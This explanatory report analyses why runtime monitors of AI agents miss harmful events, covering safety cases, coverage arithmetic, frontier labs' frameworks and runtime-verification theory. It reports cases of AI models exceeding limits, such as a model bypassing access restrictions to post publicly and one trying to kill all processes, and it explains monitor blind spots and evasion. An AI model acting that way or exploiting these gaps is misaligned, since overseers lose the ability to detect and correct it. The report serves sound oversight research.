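# Coverage Limits of Runtime Monitoring for Deployed AI Systems

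## Runtime monitors, safety cases and the meaning of coverage

Runtime monitoring is the practice of watching an AI system while it works and raising an alert or intervening when something goes wrong. It matters most for agents, AI systems that act through software tools as well as producing text. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit coalition, describes monitors that track an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and halt the agent or pass the case to a person. Developers now rely heavily on such monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names monitoring as one of three safeguards for the company's more capable models, alongside security measures and alignment (the work of making a system behave as its developers intend). Coverage is the share of harmful events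 that monitoring would catch in time to act, and it depends on more than the quality of the detector.

Suppose a payments company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in its billing software. The agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called the harness. The model reads the task, writes out its reasoning and requests a tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, perhaps for hours. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. It holds a credential for the company's code store and downloads software packages from a server that other teams also use. The runtime monitor is another program, sometimes backed by human reviewers, that checks all this activity during the work or soon after. It often works from the trace, which is the recorded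 sequence of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results.

### What a monitor can read

The inputs are the task and everything the model reads while doing it. They show what someone asked for and whether a file or web page contained instructions that the company never gave. The outputs are the finished code and the closing message, which show what the agent delivered and what it claims to have done. Those claims need to be checked against other evidence. For example, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval.

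Written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. If the coding agent writes that it will delete the failing test because the bug is too hard to fix, a reviewer has far more evidence than the deletion alone would provide. But written reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI on a decrease in "monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current monitoring.

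Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to recognise patterns in them that may never appear in the text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes running two probes before each action. One estimates whether the task needs a tool, and the other estimates how risky the coming call is. The monitor then allows the call, sends it for review or blocks it. A standard agent has no such check, so a wrong tool call becomes visible only after it runs. OpenAI already uses activation probes as the first stage of its monitoring, but according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer checks the company's frontier training runs and internal coding traffic directly, without the probes.

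Tool calls and their results record what the agent did, or at least what it asked the harness to do. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) tested whether such visible behaviour can predict failing runs, using two web-browsing benchmarks and five underlying models. Signals from visible behaviour predicted failure about as well as signals from inside the model, although internal or simpler signals did better in some combinations of benchmark and model. This result is encouraging for operators who have no access to a model's internals. But an agent that fails at a web task isn't hiding anything, so the result may not apply to an agent that is trying to conceal what it does.

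A tool record also contains no results for calls that never happened. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares the numbers in an agent's answer with the results its tools returned, so it has nothing to compare when an agent invents a result without calling any tool.

Network and system logs come from the machines around the agent. They show which connections opened, which processes ran and which account read which file, and they can contradict the trace. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on OpenAI's monitoring system, the last automated stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other telemetry in sensitive workloads before it decides whether to alert a person. A second record is useful because an agent may edit its own activity logs. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, the software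 researcher Chetan Arora of Monash University lists this among the behaviours that current systems are particularly likely to miss.

*A^2E* (2026), an auditing engine for agents, collects these signals by attaching to the software framework in which the agent runs and labelling each trace entry as an agent, chain, model call, tool or skill. A monitor that works from the trace alone cannot recover anything that such an attachment misses.

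### Holding an action or reviewing it afterwards

Some monitors hold an action until a check clears it. When the coding agent asks to delete a database table, the harness holds the request and runs the command only if the monitor permits it. Other monitors read the trace as it grows or after the work ends, so the table may be gone before they reach a verdict. A late verdict can prompt a repair but can't prevent the deletion. In its records, Ferrando's monitoring software distinguishes a "decision event", which holds the operation until the monitors return a verdict, from an "observation event", which only reports the operation.

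Holding an action prevents harm only under the conditions Ferrando lists. Every effect must pass through a checkpoint. Checks and effects must run one at a time, so that the monitor evaluates the current situation. A mandatory monitor must reject every unsafe request, and the action must stop if the monitor rejects it or fails. A single tool outside the checkpoint breaks the guarantee, as does a "fail-open" setting, which lets the action go ahead when the monitor doesn't respond. Operators have a reason to choose that setting, since the alternative stops the agent's work whenever the monitor is down.

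Reviewing a longer stretch of activity provides more context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, whose steps could each look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The company added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. Such a monitor may be too late to stop the action that revealed the problem, but it can still stop the next one.

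This kind of monitoring involves a delay. NDTV Profit reports that for OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal coding traffic, the AI reviewer checks the work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Its August post sets a target of 30 minutes between the system surfacing a concern and an alert going out. For the most serious alerts, staff are to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Up to an hour could therefore pass between the system surfacing a concern and staff pausing the activity, while deleting a table takes seconds.

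A long-running OpenAI model was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them to a public code repository. OpenAI closed the post quickly but still too late, because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Partnership on AI ties the strength of checks to the stakes of an action, how easily someone can undo it and how much freedom the agent has. By that standard, payments, deletions and sent messages need stronger controls than work in a test environment.

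### What there is to monitor

An operator might watch for more than an agent's misconduct. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts monitoring into six categories drawn from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It uses "monitoring" for any measurement after a system goes into at least partial operation, so the categories cover much more than runtime monitoring. The right-hand column applies each category to the coding agent.

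| Category | NIST's question | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do its fixes still pass review as often as last month? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Is the package server answering? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Can an engineer tell from its summary what it changed? |
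| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Did text planted in a file redirect it? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does it store card data only where the rules allow? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Is it spreading one flaw through many companies' software? |

The runtime monitors that AI developers describe are closest to the security row. OpenAI's automated investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A package server that fails under the agent's requests would belong in the operational row, and at many companies a different team would monitor it with different tools.

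### Safety cases, threat classes and hazards

What a monitor looks for often follows from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea comes from older industries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and much of the AI literature borrows its definition from the British Ministry of Defence. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines a safety case more briefly as an argument that an AI system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. A safety case for the coding agent might consist of three claims: the agent could steal customer data only through a few routes, a monitor watches each of them, and tests show the monitor works.

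An argument of this kind uses threat classes. A threat class is a kind of harm or misbehaviour, such as data theft, that the safety case or the monitor treats as one category. Safety engineers use a related term, "hazardous event", for an event that can cause harm. Feakins and colleagues liken it to what AI safety writers call a threat model.

Hazard is a broader term. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on the hazard-analysis method STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), defines it as a condition of the system that will lead to a loss if it coincides with certain worst-case conditions in the environment. Suppose the coding agent's credential also opens the live billing database. That access is a hazard even if the agent never misbehaves, in which case a monitor has no suspicious action to flag. A hazard inventory lists the hazards that a developer or operator has identified.

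Two further terms describe how harm can arise without any person or machine attempting it. A dependency is a service, supplier, credential or piece of software that the agent or its monitor needs in order to work. The package server is a dependency for the coding agent and for every other team that uses the server. A side effect is a change outside the assigned task that the agent or its operation causes, such as test files that fill a shared disk until another team's job fails. In a later test, OpenAI's long-running model nearly caused a large side effect. When commands hung, it tried to end every process that it had permission to end on the machine, and only a time-out kept the command from executing. OpenAI's new safeguards missed the case, which OpenAI judged low in severity.

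### Coverage as a chain of shares

The word "coverage" has several meanings in this literature. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, it means the share of tasks on which the monitor lets the agent answer, so 97.2% coverage for one model means the monitor rarely stepped in. Elsewhere it often means workload coverage, the share of a system's activity that has a monitor attached. The coverage that matters for safety is the share of harmful events that lead to a timely alert.

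An event has to pass five tests to end that way. It has to occur in a monitored workload, and an engineer may have launched the coding agent on an experimental machine with no monitor. It has to leave a mark in the recorded signals, which it won't if a package that the agent installed alters a file after recording stops. It has to belong to a class that the monitor looks for. The monitor then has to flag it, and the flag has to come while someone can still act. Coverage is the product of the five shares, each of them taken only among the events that passed the tests before it:

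coverage = P(monitored) × P(recorded | monitored) × P(in class | monitored, recorded) × P(flagged | monitored, recorded, in class) × P(in time | all of these)

The fourth share is recall, which tests of monitors are usually designed to measure. Suppose a hypothetical company's coding agents cause 1,000 harmful events in a year.

| Condition | Share | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful events | | 1,000 |
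| Occurs in a monitored workload | 0.85 | 850 |
| Leaves a mark in the recorded signals | 0.90 | 765 |
| Belongs to a class the monitor looks for | 0.60 | 459 |
| The monitor flags it | 0.90 | 413 |
| The flag comes in time | 0.80 | 330 |

The company can truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of what it looks for, but coverage is only about 0.33, so about two in three harmful events are not stopped. Perfect recall would raise coverage only to about 0.37. Widening the classes so that the third share rises from 0.60 to 0.90 would raise it to about 0.50, provided that the monitor does as well on the new classes as on the old.

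Ferrando's experiment shows the same pattern on a small scale. Scripted workflows made six unsafe requests: four concerned outgoing reports and two lacked a valid approval. A monitor that inspected the content and destination of reports blocked the first four and let the other two through. Its recall on report requests was therefore four out of four, but a third of all the unsafe requests still went ahead. When a second monitor checked approvals, no unsafe requests went ahead. Ferrando built the requests to suit the two monitors, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

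The product of the five shares is exact only if they all describe the same population of events, which they seldom will in practice. Testers tend to measure recall on events they planted, which may be easier to spot than real ones. Workload coverage is a poor stand-in for the first share, because harm isn't spread evenly across activity. If a company monitors 95% of its agents' work and the remaining 5% includes its riskiest experiments, the first share could be far below 0.95. The share could be higher than the workload figure if the company monitors the riskiest work first. The product also weights all events equally, so a deleted scratch file counts as much as a deleted customer database.

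The third share, the fraction of harmful events that fall inside the monitor's classes, is the hardest to estimate. An operator can stage a theft to test whether the monitor flags it and how quickly. But to estimate this fraction, the operator would need a count of all harmful events, including kinds nobody thought to list.

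## How a safety case narrows what is monitored

The threat classes a monitor looks for usually depend on decisions the developer made long before anyone wrote the monitor. The developer chooses which losses to consider, then the threat classes, then the assumptions, safeguards and alert rules. Each step covers only what the previous one kept.

### From losses to alert rules

The company's safety team first decides which losses it wants to rule out. Suppose it chooses any single incident that costs more than $10 million. A deleted billing table that costs $200,000 to restore is then out of scope, and so are sixty such deletions in a year, although together they cost $12 million. Published frameworks use far higher thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes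 to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident.

The team next chooses threat classes by asking how the agent could cause a $10 million loss. It picks two, theft of customer data and sabotage of the payment code. These classes exclude an outage of the shared package server, even one that costs $30 million, because an agent that overloads a server with ordinary requests is neither stealing nor sabotaging. What a class covers depends heavily on its wording. For its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a threat in which a model could "autonomously exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of significant harm later. The overloaded server would fit that description only on a strained reading.

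The team then writes down its assumptions, for example that the agent's credential gives access only to the code store. Nobody builds an alert for reads of the live billing database, because the team assumes the agent can't reach it. If the credential does give access to the database, the monitor's rules won't cover anything the agent does there.

When the team chooses safeguards, it assigns some threats to the sandbox, some to human code review and the rest to the monitor. A threat assigned to the sandbox or code review may go unmonitored, and then that safeguard can fail without an alert. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly spreads its argument about misaligned models across eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. A developer that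 relies on a model's inability to do something has less reason to monitor for it. For harmful manipulation, by contrast, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

Finally, the team has to turn "theft of customer data" into a rule. It tells its AI reviewer to raise an alert when the agent sends customer records to an address outside the company. That rule misses records copied to a shared internal folder, where anyone could take them later.

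### Why an excluded event leaves the argument intact

The finished safety case has roughly this form: under assumptions A, the chance that an event in classes C causes a loss above severity S is acceptably low. The server outage isn't in C and the loss from the deleted table is below S, so neither would contradict the safety case even if the company learned of both. If the company doesn't monitor for these events and so never learns of them, nothing prompts it to revise C.

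Such events could be evidence only against a further claim, that C contains every class that matters. Anthropic's report makes such a claim under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". That claim is in the report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, so an unforeseen form of sabotage could be evidence against it, but an outage caused by an obedient agent presumably could not.

The overall rating has the same limits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Both ratings cover only catastrophic harm, so either would be compatible with a year of expensive accidents in customers' databases.

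### What the published frameworks cover

OpenAI's framework has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It is also the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. The Code names the same four risks and requires signatories to its safety chapter to look for others.

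Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, is organised around four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth the automation of research in fields such as AI. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels for CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment.

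| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes, threat models still in development | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes, exploratory | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
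| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes, partly exploratory | Yes, for sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Yes, exploratory | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Within loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not one of the four |

The frameworks also differ in where they apply and how they define severity. OpenAI's processes apply to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Anthropic includes some internal models, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It sets no figure for catastrophic risk but gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of it.

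None of the four documents has a separate category for ordinary losses. For example, the package server could fail under the coding agent's requests, and forty teams could lose a day's work. The agent could also clear a table of live data that it mistook for test data, or ship a faulty fix that makes the payments company double-charge thousands of shoppers who have never heard of the agent. None of these losses requires a weapon, a cyber attack, a manipulation campaign or a model that people can't direct or shut down.

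Developers do give such events some attention. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for risks that the scaling policy leaves out. OpenAI has an incident response plan with a broader scope, and it lists automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press as ways it might learn of an incident. If no monitor covers a harm, the developer can learn of it only from people, such as a shopper who complains after paying a double charge.

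### The dispute over scope

The first argument for a narrow safety case is that some harms are much more severe than others. A pandemic can't be reversed, whereas a company can restore a deleted table or refund a double charge. Anthropic says it doesn't extend its scaling policy to every obligation it faces because it wants to keep the policy focused on its central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

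Feakins and colleagues reply that a severity cut-off is hard to apply to causes. Their example is goal misspecification, in which a system pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars in damage, or when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths, and who decides. The same flaw may cause a small loss in one deployment and a very large one in another, so a team that waits for the large loss has already ignored the evidence from the small one.

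Reviewers also have limited time. The misalignment section of Anthropic's report runs from page 17 to past page 80. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review for the evaluation organisation METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed only that section and called their work "relatively lightweight". Adding outages and accidental deletions would lengthen such a report and might leave less attention for catastrophic risks.

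Older industries have ways to keep a long list of hazards manageable. Feakins and colleagues point to hazard logs, which track the hazards an organisation must reduce and can link each one to an action. They also describe the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the person responsible for a risk accept what remains once further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A minor hazard can then be logged and given a named owner without a lengthy argument.

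A narrow claim is also often easier to test. OpenAI ties its categories to tiers of capability and decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. Testers can try to refute the claim that a model can't build a working exploit against a hardened system, but they can't realistically test the claim that it will cause no harm. Still, testability supports a narrow safety case less than it seems to. OpenAI is in the early stages of assessing harmful manipulation, so it lacks mature tests for at least one of its four named categories. Outages and deletions, by contrast, happen often enough to count. A company can check a claim about them against last year's records, which it can't do for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

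Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to how developers justify the word "safe". They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument. In their view, much of the AI literature instead treats a system as safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. They want a safety case to cover the whole life of the system, including training choices, the organisation around it and the years after release.

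Part of this criticism applies less to the 2026 documents. Anthropic's report makes claims about its models' training processes and internal use, and OpenAI allows for risk assessment during development and after deployment. But the range of harms covered has widened much less than the range of stages, and it matters more for monitoring.

The whole-system approach also needs more evidence. The worked example in Feakins and colleagues' paper has a top-level goal of avoiding catastrophic impact and covers two hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developers' aims). They present these as two among many, but the example also leaves out the ordinary harms, and it doesn't show that anyone could write or review the full version for a general-purpose model.

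Small accidents can warn of catastrophes when the two share causes. The credential that lets the coding agent delete live data by mistake would also let a misaligned successor sabotage it, so a team that ignores the accident misses a chance to learn about the risk from a less harmful failure. In other cases the link is weak. A crashed package server, for example, is almost no evidence of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. A developer could reasonably keep its catastrophic safety case narrow and build its monitors from a wider hazard inventory, but it could not reasonably use the narrow case as proof that the whole system is safe.

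### What silence supports

Suppose the coding agent's monitor raises no alert for a year. How much has the company learned? Let λ be the average number of data thefts a year and r the chance that any one of them triggers an alert. If thefts occur independently of one another, then

P(no alerts in a year) = e^(−λr)

After a year without alerts, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, a theft rate above about 3/r a year, where r is the probability that the monitor detects a given theft. That limit is about 3.3 thefts a year if r is 0.9, and 10 if r is 0.3. For a class that the monitor doesn't look for, r is zero, so a year without alerts sets no limit.

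Even the best of these figures only weakly supports a claim about catastrophes. With r at 0.9, a company would need more than 330 years without a detection to show that an event happens less than once a century. Developers therefore have to look for attempts and early steps, which should be more frequent than the harm itself. This helps only if the harm has early steps that the monitor can detect.

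The formula also treats r as a fixed property of the monitor, but an agent that tries to avoid detection can lower it. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers allow for this. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. The company's tests might put r at 0.9 for thefts its own staff staged, even if the true figure for a capable, uncooperative agent were close to zero. The company could not then tell from a log without alerts whether the agent had behaved well or evaded the monitor.

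The monitor also has to be running. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on its contractors' chats. Biological weapons are a central threat class in Anthropic's policy, but the absence of blocked requests in those chats doesn't show what the contractors asked for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes extending after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of the company's internal use of frontier agents. Before the extension, a lack of alerts from the newly covered work was no evidence of good behaviour, and "most" means that some internal use is still not covered. OpenAI's July 2026 incident also involved a workload without its monitors.

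So the payments company could defend a statement like this: "From January to June the monitor ran on 95% of the agent's sessions and raised no alert for data theft. It flagged 90% of the thefts we staged. If real thefts are as easy to spot as staged ones, the monitored sessions are unlikely to have contained more than about three." This claims much less than "the agent is safe", but an outsider can check every part of it.

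### Declaring what is left out

A safety case can state its exclusions openly, so that readers don't have to infer them. Anthropic did this with its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to the version history of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026), the standard at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. The standard then covered less, but anyone who reads the footnote knows not to take the standard as evidence about these insiders.

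A useful declaration for the coding agent would also list who handles each excluded event and under what conditions the safety case would include it again.

| Left out | Reason | Who deals with it | What would reopen the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of the package server | Expected loss below $10 million | Infrastructure team | An outage that stops payments |
| Accidental deletion of live data | The agent is assumed to have no access | Database team, through backups | Any login to the live database with the agent's credential |
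| Faulty fixes that overcharge shoppers | Human code review | Payments team | A second overcharge that passed review |
| Theft by an administrator | The agent plays no part | Security team | Signs that the administrator used the agent |

The company should also list what would refute the claims it does make. Safety engineers call these possible refutations defeaters. For example, stolen customer records might turn up for sale although the monitor never raised an alert, a staged theft might go unflagged, or a new version of the model might be found to hide its reasoning. Some of the evidence should come from outside the monitor, because the monitor can't report events it missed. STPA can help find more defeaters, and indicators can track whether the assumptions still hold.

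Developers already publish parts of such a list. Anthropic's report names considerations outside the scope of its misalignment section. It also gives several ways its argument could fail. For example, the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, or may recognise tests more often. OpenAI commits to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". For models subject to the EU AI Act, it plans to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example by further training that changes a model's capabilities, new integrations that raise the risk, or a serious incident.

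An outside reviewer can test whether the exclusions are reasonable, and Anthropic's policy helps by requiring each Risk Report to state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. But a reviewer who sees only the report cannot search the company's logs for events the report omits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. The reviewers report that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their own conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

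## What can be decided from a recorded trace

Even if the payments company chose every threat class well, the trace would not be enough to answer some questions about its coding agent. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science much older than today's agents, studies which questions a monitor can answer and when. The limits established in this field apply equally to a ten-line script and to a large language model acting as a reviewer, because they depend on what the monitor receives, not on how well it reasons.

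The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) give two reasons why a monitor may fail to reach a verdict. The monitor has seen only the beginning of an execution that may continue indefinitely, and it usually sees only part of what happens. Waiting longer may resolve the first problem, but it won't reveal events that left no record.

### Safety and liveness properties

The standard definitions come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which models an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce is in the set. For example, "the agent never deletes a live table" is the set of all executions without such a deletion. Theorists often call these sequences traces, but an agent's trace is only the part of the execution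 that someone recorded.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Whenever an execution violates it, there is an identifiable point after which nothing can repair the violation. If σ is an execution and σᵢ is its first i states, then P is a safety property when

for every σ not in P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any continuation β

The rule about live tables qualifies because restoring the table from a backup doesn't change the fact that the agent deleted it. The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech, since it describes the form of a requirement and not its importance.

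A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Suppose the coding agent switches off a billing test while it works and must eventually switch it back on. After an hour the test is still off, but the agent could still switch it on, so no finite record proves a violation. P is a liveness property when

for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P

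Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Leave the old billing table alone until the backup finishes" forbids touching the table early, and in Alpern and Schneider's reading of "until" it also requires the backup to finish eventually. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every execution except those in S but not in P. The executions in both S and L are exactly those in P. L must be a liveness property. If some finite beginning had no continuation in L, all its continuations would be in S but not in P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, contradicting the choice of S.

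Any requirement on single executions can be split into two parts, and an operator can detect violations of only one of them from a finite record.

### What a monitor can enforce

Preventing a violation takes more than recognising one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break the policy. Such a monitor observes only the steps so far, not what the program would have done in other circumstances, so it has to judge each execution on its own. It must stop any execution that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would make it acceptable, because the program might halt before taking them. It must also reject any unacceptable execution after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any policy meeting these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor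 of this kind can't exactly enforce any other policy.

In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, the monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. Another policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether a read has happened, and it stops the program at the next attempt to send. But the policy holds only if the monitor's definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be deep in the system.

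A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. The rule "Switch the test back on within 30 minutes" is violated if the test is still off when the 30 minutes end, so a monitor can detect the violation. Preventing it is harder for a monitor that can only halt the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider therefore concludes that no such monitor can enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, although it could enforce a maximum number of the program's own steps. At the payments company, a monitor can detect that another team has waited more than 60 seconds for the package server, but halting the coding agent after 59 seconds doesn't guarantee that the server will answer within the next second.

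*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) builds this distinction into the theory by separating actions the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The harness can hold the agent's tool calls, but it can only observe the clock and the other teams' jobs. Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor can respond only by stopping the program. A monitor that can suppress or insert actions can enforce some further policies, for instance by turning the test back on when the session ends.

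### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A monitor needs three verdicts because the observations so far may be insufficient to decide whether a property holds. In Bollig's notes, it returns "true" if every execution compatible with the observations satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and a question mark otherwise. A "true" or "false" verdict is permanent, since further observations can only narrow the set of compatible executions.

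| Requirement on the agent | When "violated" can appear | When "satisfied" can appear | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete a live table | At the deletion | Never, while the agent could still delete one | Yes |
| Eventually switch the billing test back on | Never | When the test is on again | Yes |
| Leave the table alone until the backup finishes, and finish the backup | If the agent touches the table first | When the backup finishes | Yes |
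| Keep making new backups forever | Never | Never | No |

The last column uses a definition that Bollig credits to Pnueli and Zaks. A property is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some finite continuation would lead to a definite verdict. All safety properties are monitorable. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) has a small example with the same form as the backup rule. While the table is untouched and the backup unfinished, the verdict is undecided, but one more event could decide it either way. The endless series of backups is not monitorable, because any finite record could continue with infinitely many more backups or with none. Researchers call a record an "ugly" prefix if no continuation can produce a verdict.

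*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) contrasts this definition with a weaker one, which requires only that some prefix is not ugly. Take the rule "make a permanent archive copy in the first step, or else keep making backups forever". The monitor can return "satisfied" at once if the agent makes the copy first, but otherwise it will never reach a verdict. Such a rule may still be worth monitoring if most sessions begin with the copy.

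Monitorability means only that a verdict remains possible. If an agent never deletes a live table, a monitor checking for such deletions stays undecided for as long as the agent keeps access to the database. So the absence of an alert on a safety property normally means "undecided", not "satisfied". Ferrando likewise notes that when a monitor looks only for violations, the lack of a violation so far doesn't mean the property holds.

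Extra information about the system can let a monitor reach a verdict sooner. For example, if the harness withdraws the agent's only database credential, the monitor can return "satisfied" for the rest of that session. Once a session ends, nothing further can happen, so a monitor that recorded every relevant event can decide even a liveness property, such as whether the agent ever switched the test back on.

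These definitions apply only when someone has stated the requirement exactly. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating agents, point out that goals such as "use tools safely" or "escalate appropriately" are only partly specified and depend on context. Much of what an operator wants from an agent may therefore never be stated exactly enough for the definitions to apply.

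### Two executions with the same record

A harmless request and one that crashes a server can leave identical traces if the agent's trace records the request and the reply but not the server's load. Suppose a coding agent asks a shared package server for a large package on Monday. Its permissions allow the request, the server has spare capacity, and the download does no harm. On Tuesday the agent makes the same request, but other teams' jobs are using nearly all of the server's capacity. The agent gets its package, and a few seconds later the server fails, causing forty teams' jobs to fail too.

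If a harmful execution h and a harmless execution g produce the same trace, no monitor that reads only the trace can judge both correctly. Let obs(x) be what the monitor receives from execution x. The monitor's verdict is a function M of what it receives, so obs(h) = obs(g) implies M(obs(h)) = M(obs(g)). But the correct verdicts on h and g differ, so M is wrong about at least one of them.

Randomness doesn't help either. If the monitor flags this record with probability q, it flags both the harmful download and the harmless one with probability q. To catch every harmful download, it would also have to flag every harmless one that leaves the same record. The monitor can estimate how often such requests cause harm, but if that is once in 10,000 requests, flagging them all would produce 9,999 false alarms for every harmful request caught.

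Ferrando proves the general version. A monitor can give exact answers from its observations if and only if any two executions that produce the same observations have the same correct answer. His example is an agent that must have approval for a particular incident before it reports on that incident. In a test with six unsafe report requests and two safe ones, the monitor judged all eight correctly when it received the incident identifiers. When Ferrando removed the identifiers, the monitor could not distinguish approval for one incident from approval for another, and it allowed one unsafe report. When he hid the approvals, it blocked both safe requests. The rules were the same each time, so the errors came entirely from the missing information.

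Filtering that looks harmless can also remove information. One of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six observations. If an operator drops routine diagnostic events to save money, fewer observations separate the approval from the action, so an old approval looks recent.

The argument applies only while the records stay identical. If the trace includes timings and the server replied more slowly on Tuesday, the monitor can use that difference. Evidence may also arrive later. Bollig describes several small systems in which the error itself is invisible. In one, a visible signal always follows within two steps, so the observer soon knows that an error occurred. In another, the signal always comes eventually, but the delay has no limit, so a monitor certain to detect the error could still detect it too late to act on it. In a system where no signal ever follows, faulty and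 fault-free runs always look the same.

The payments company can therefore fix this by giving the monitor a reading of the server's load, which a better reviewer model can't replace. The company can then write an ordinary safety property, such as "never start a large download when the server is more than 90% full". The harness could instead refuse all large downloads, which would prevent Tuesday's failure but also block Monday's harmless work. As Ferrando notes, such caution doesn't recover the missing information.

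### Leaks and coordination

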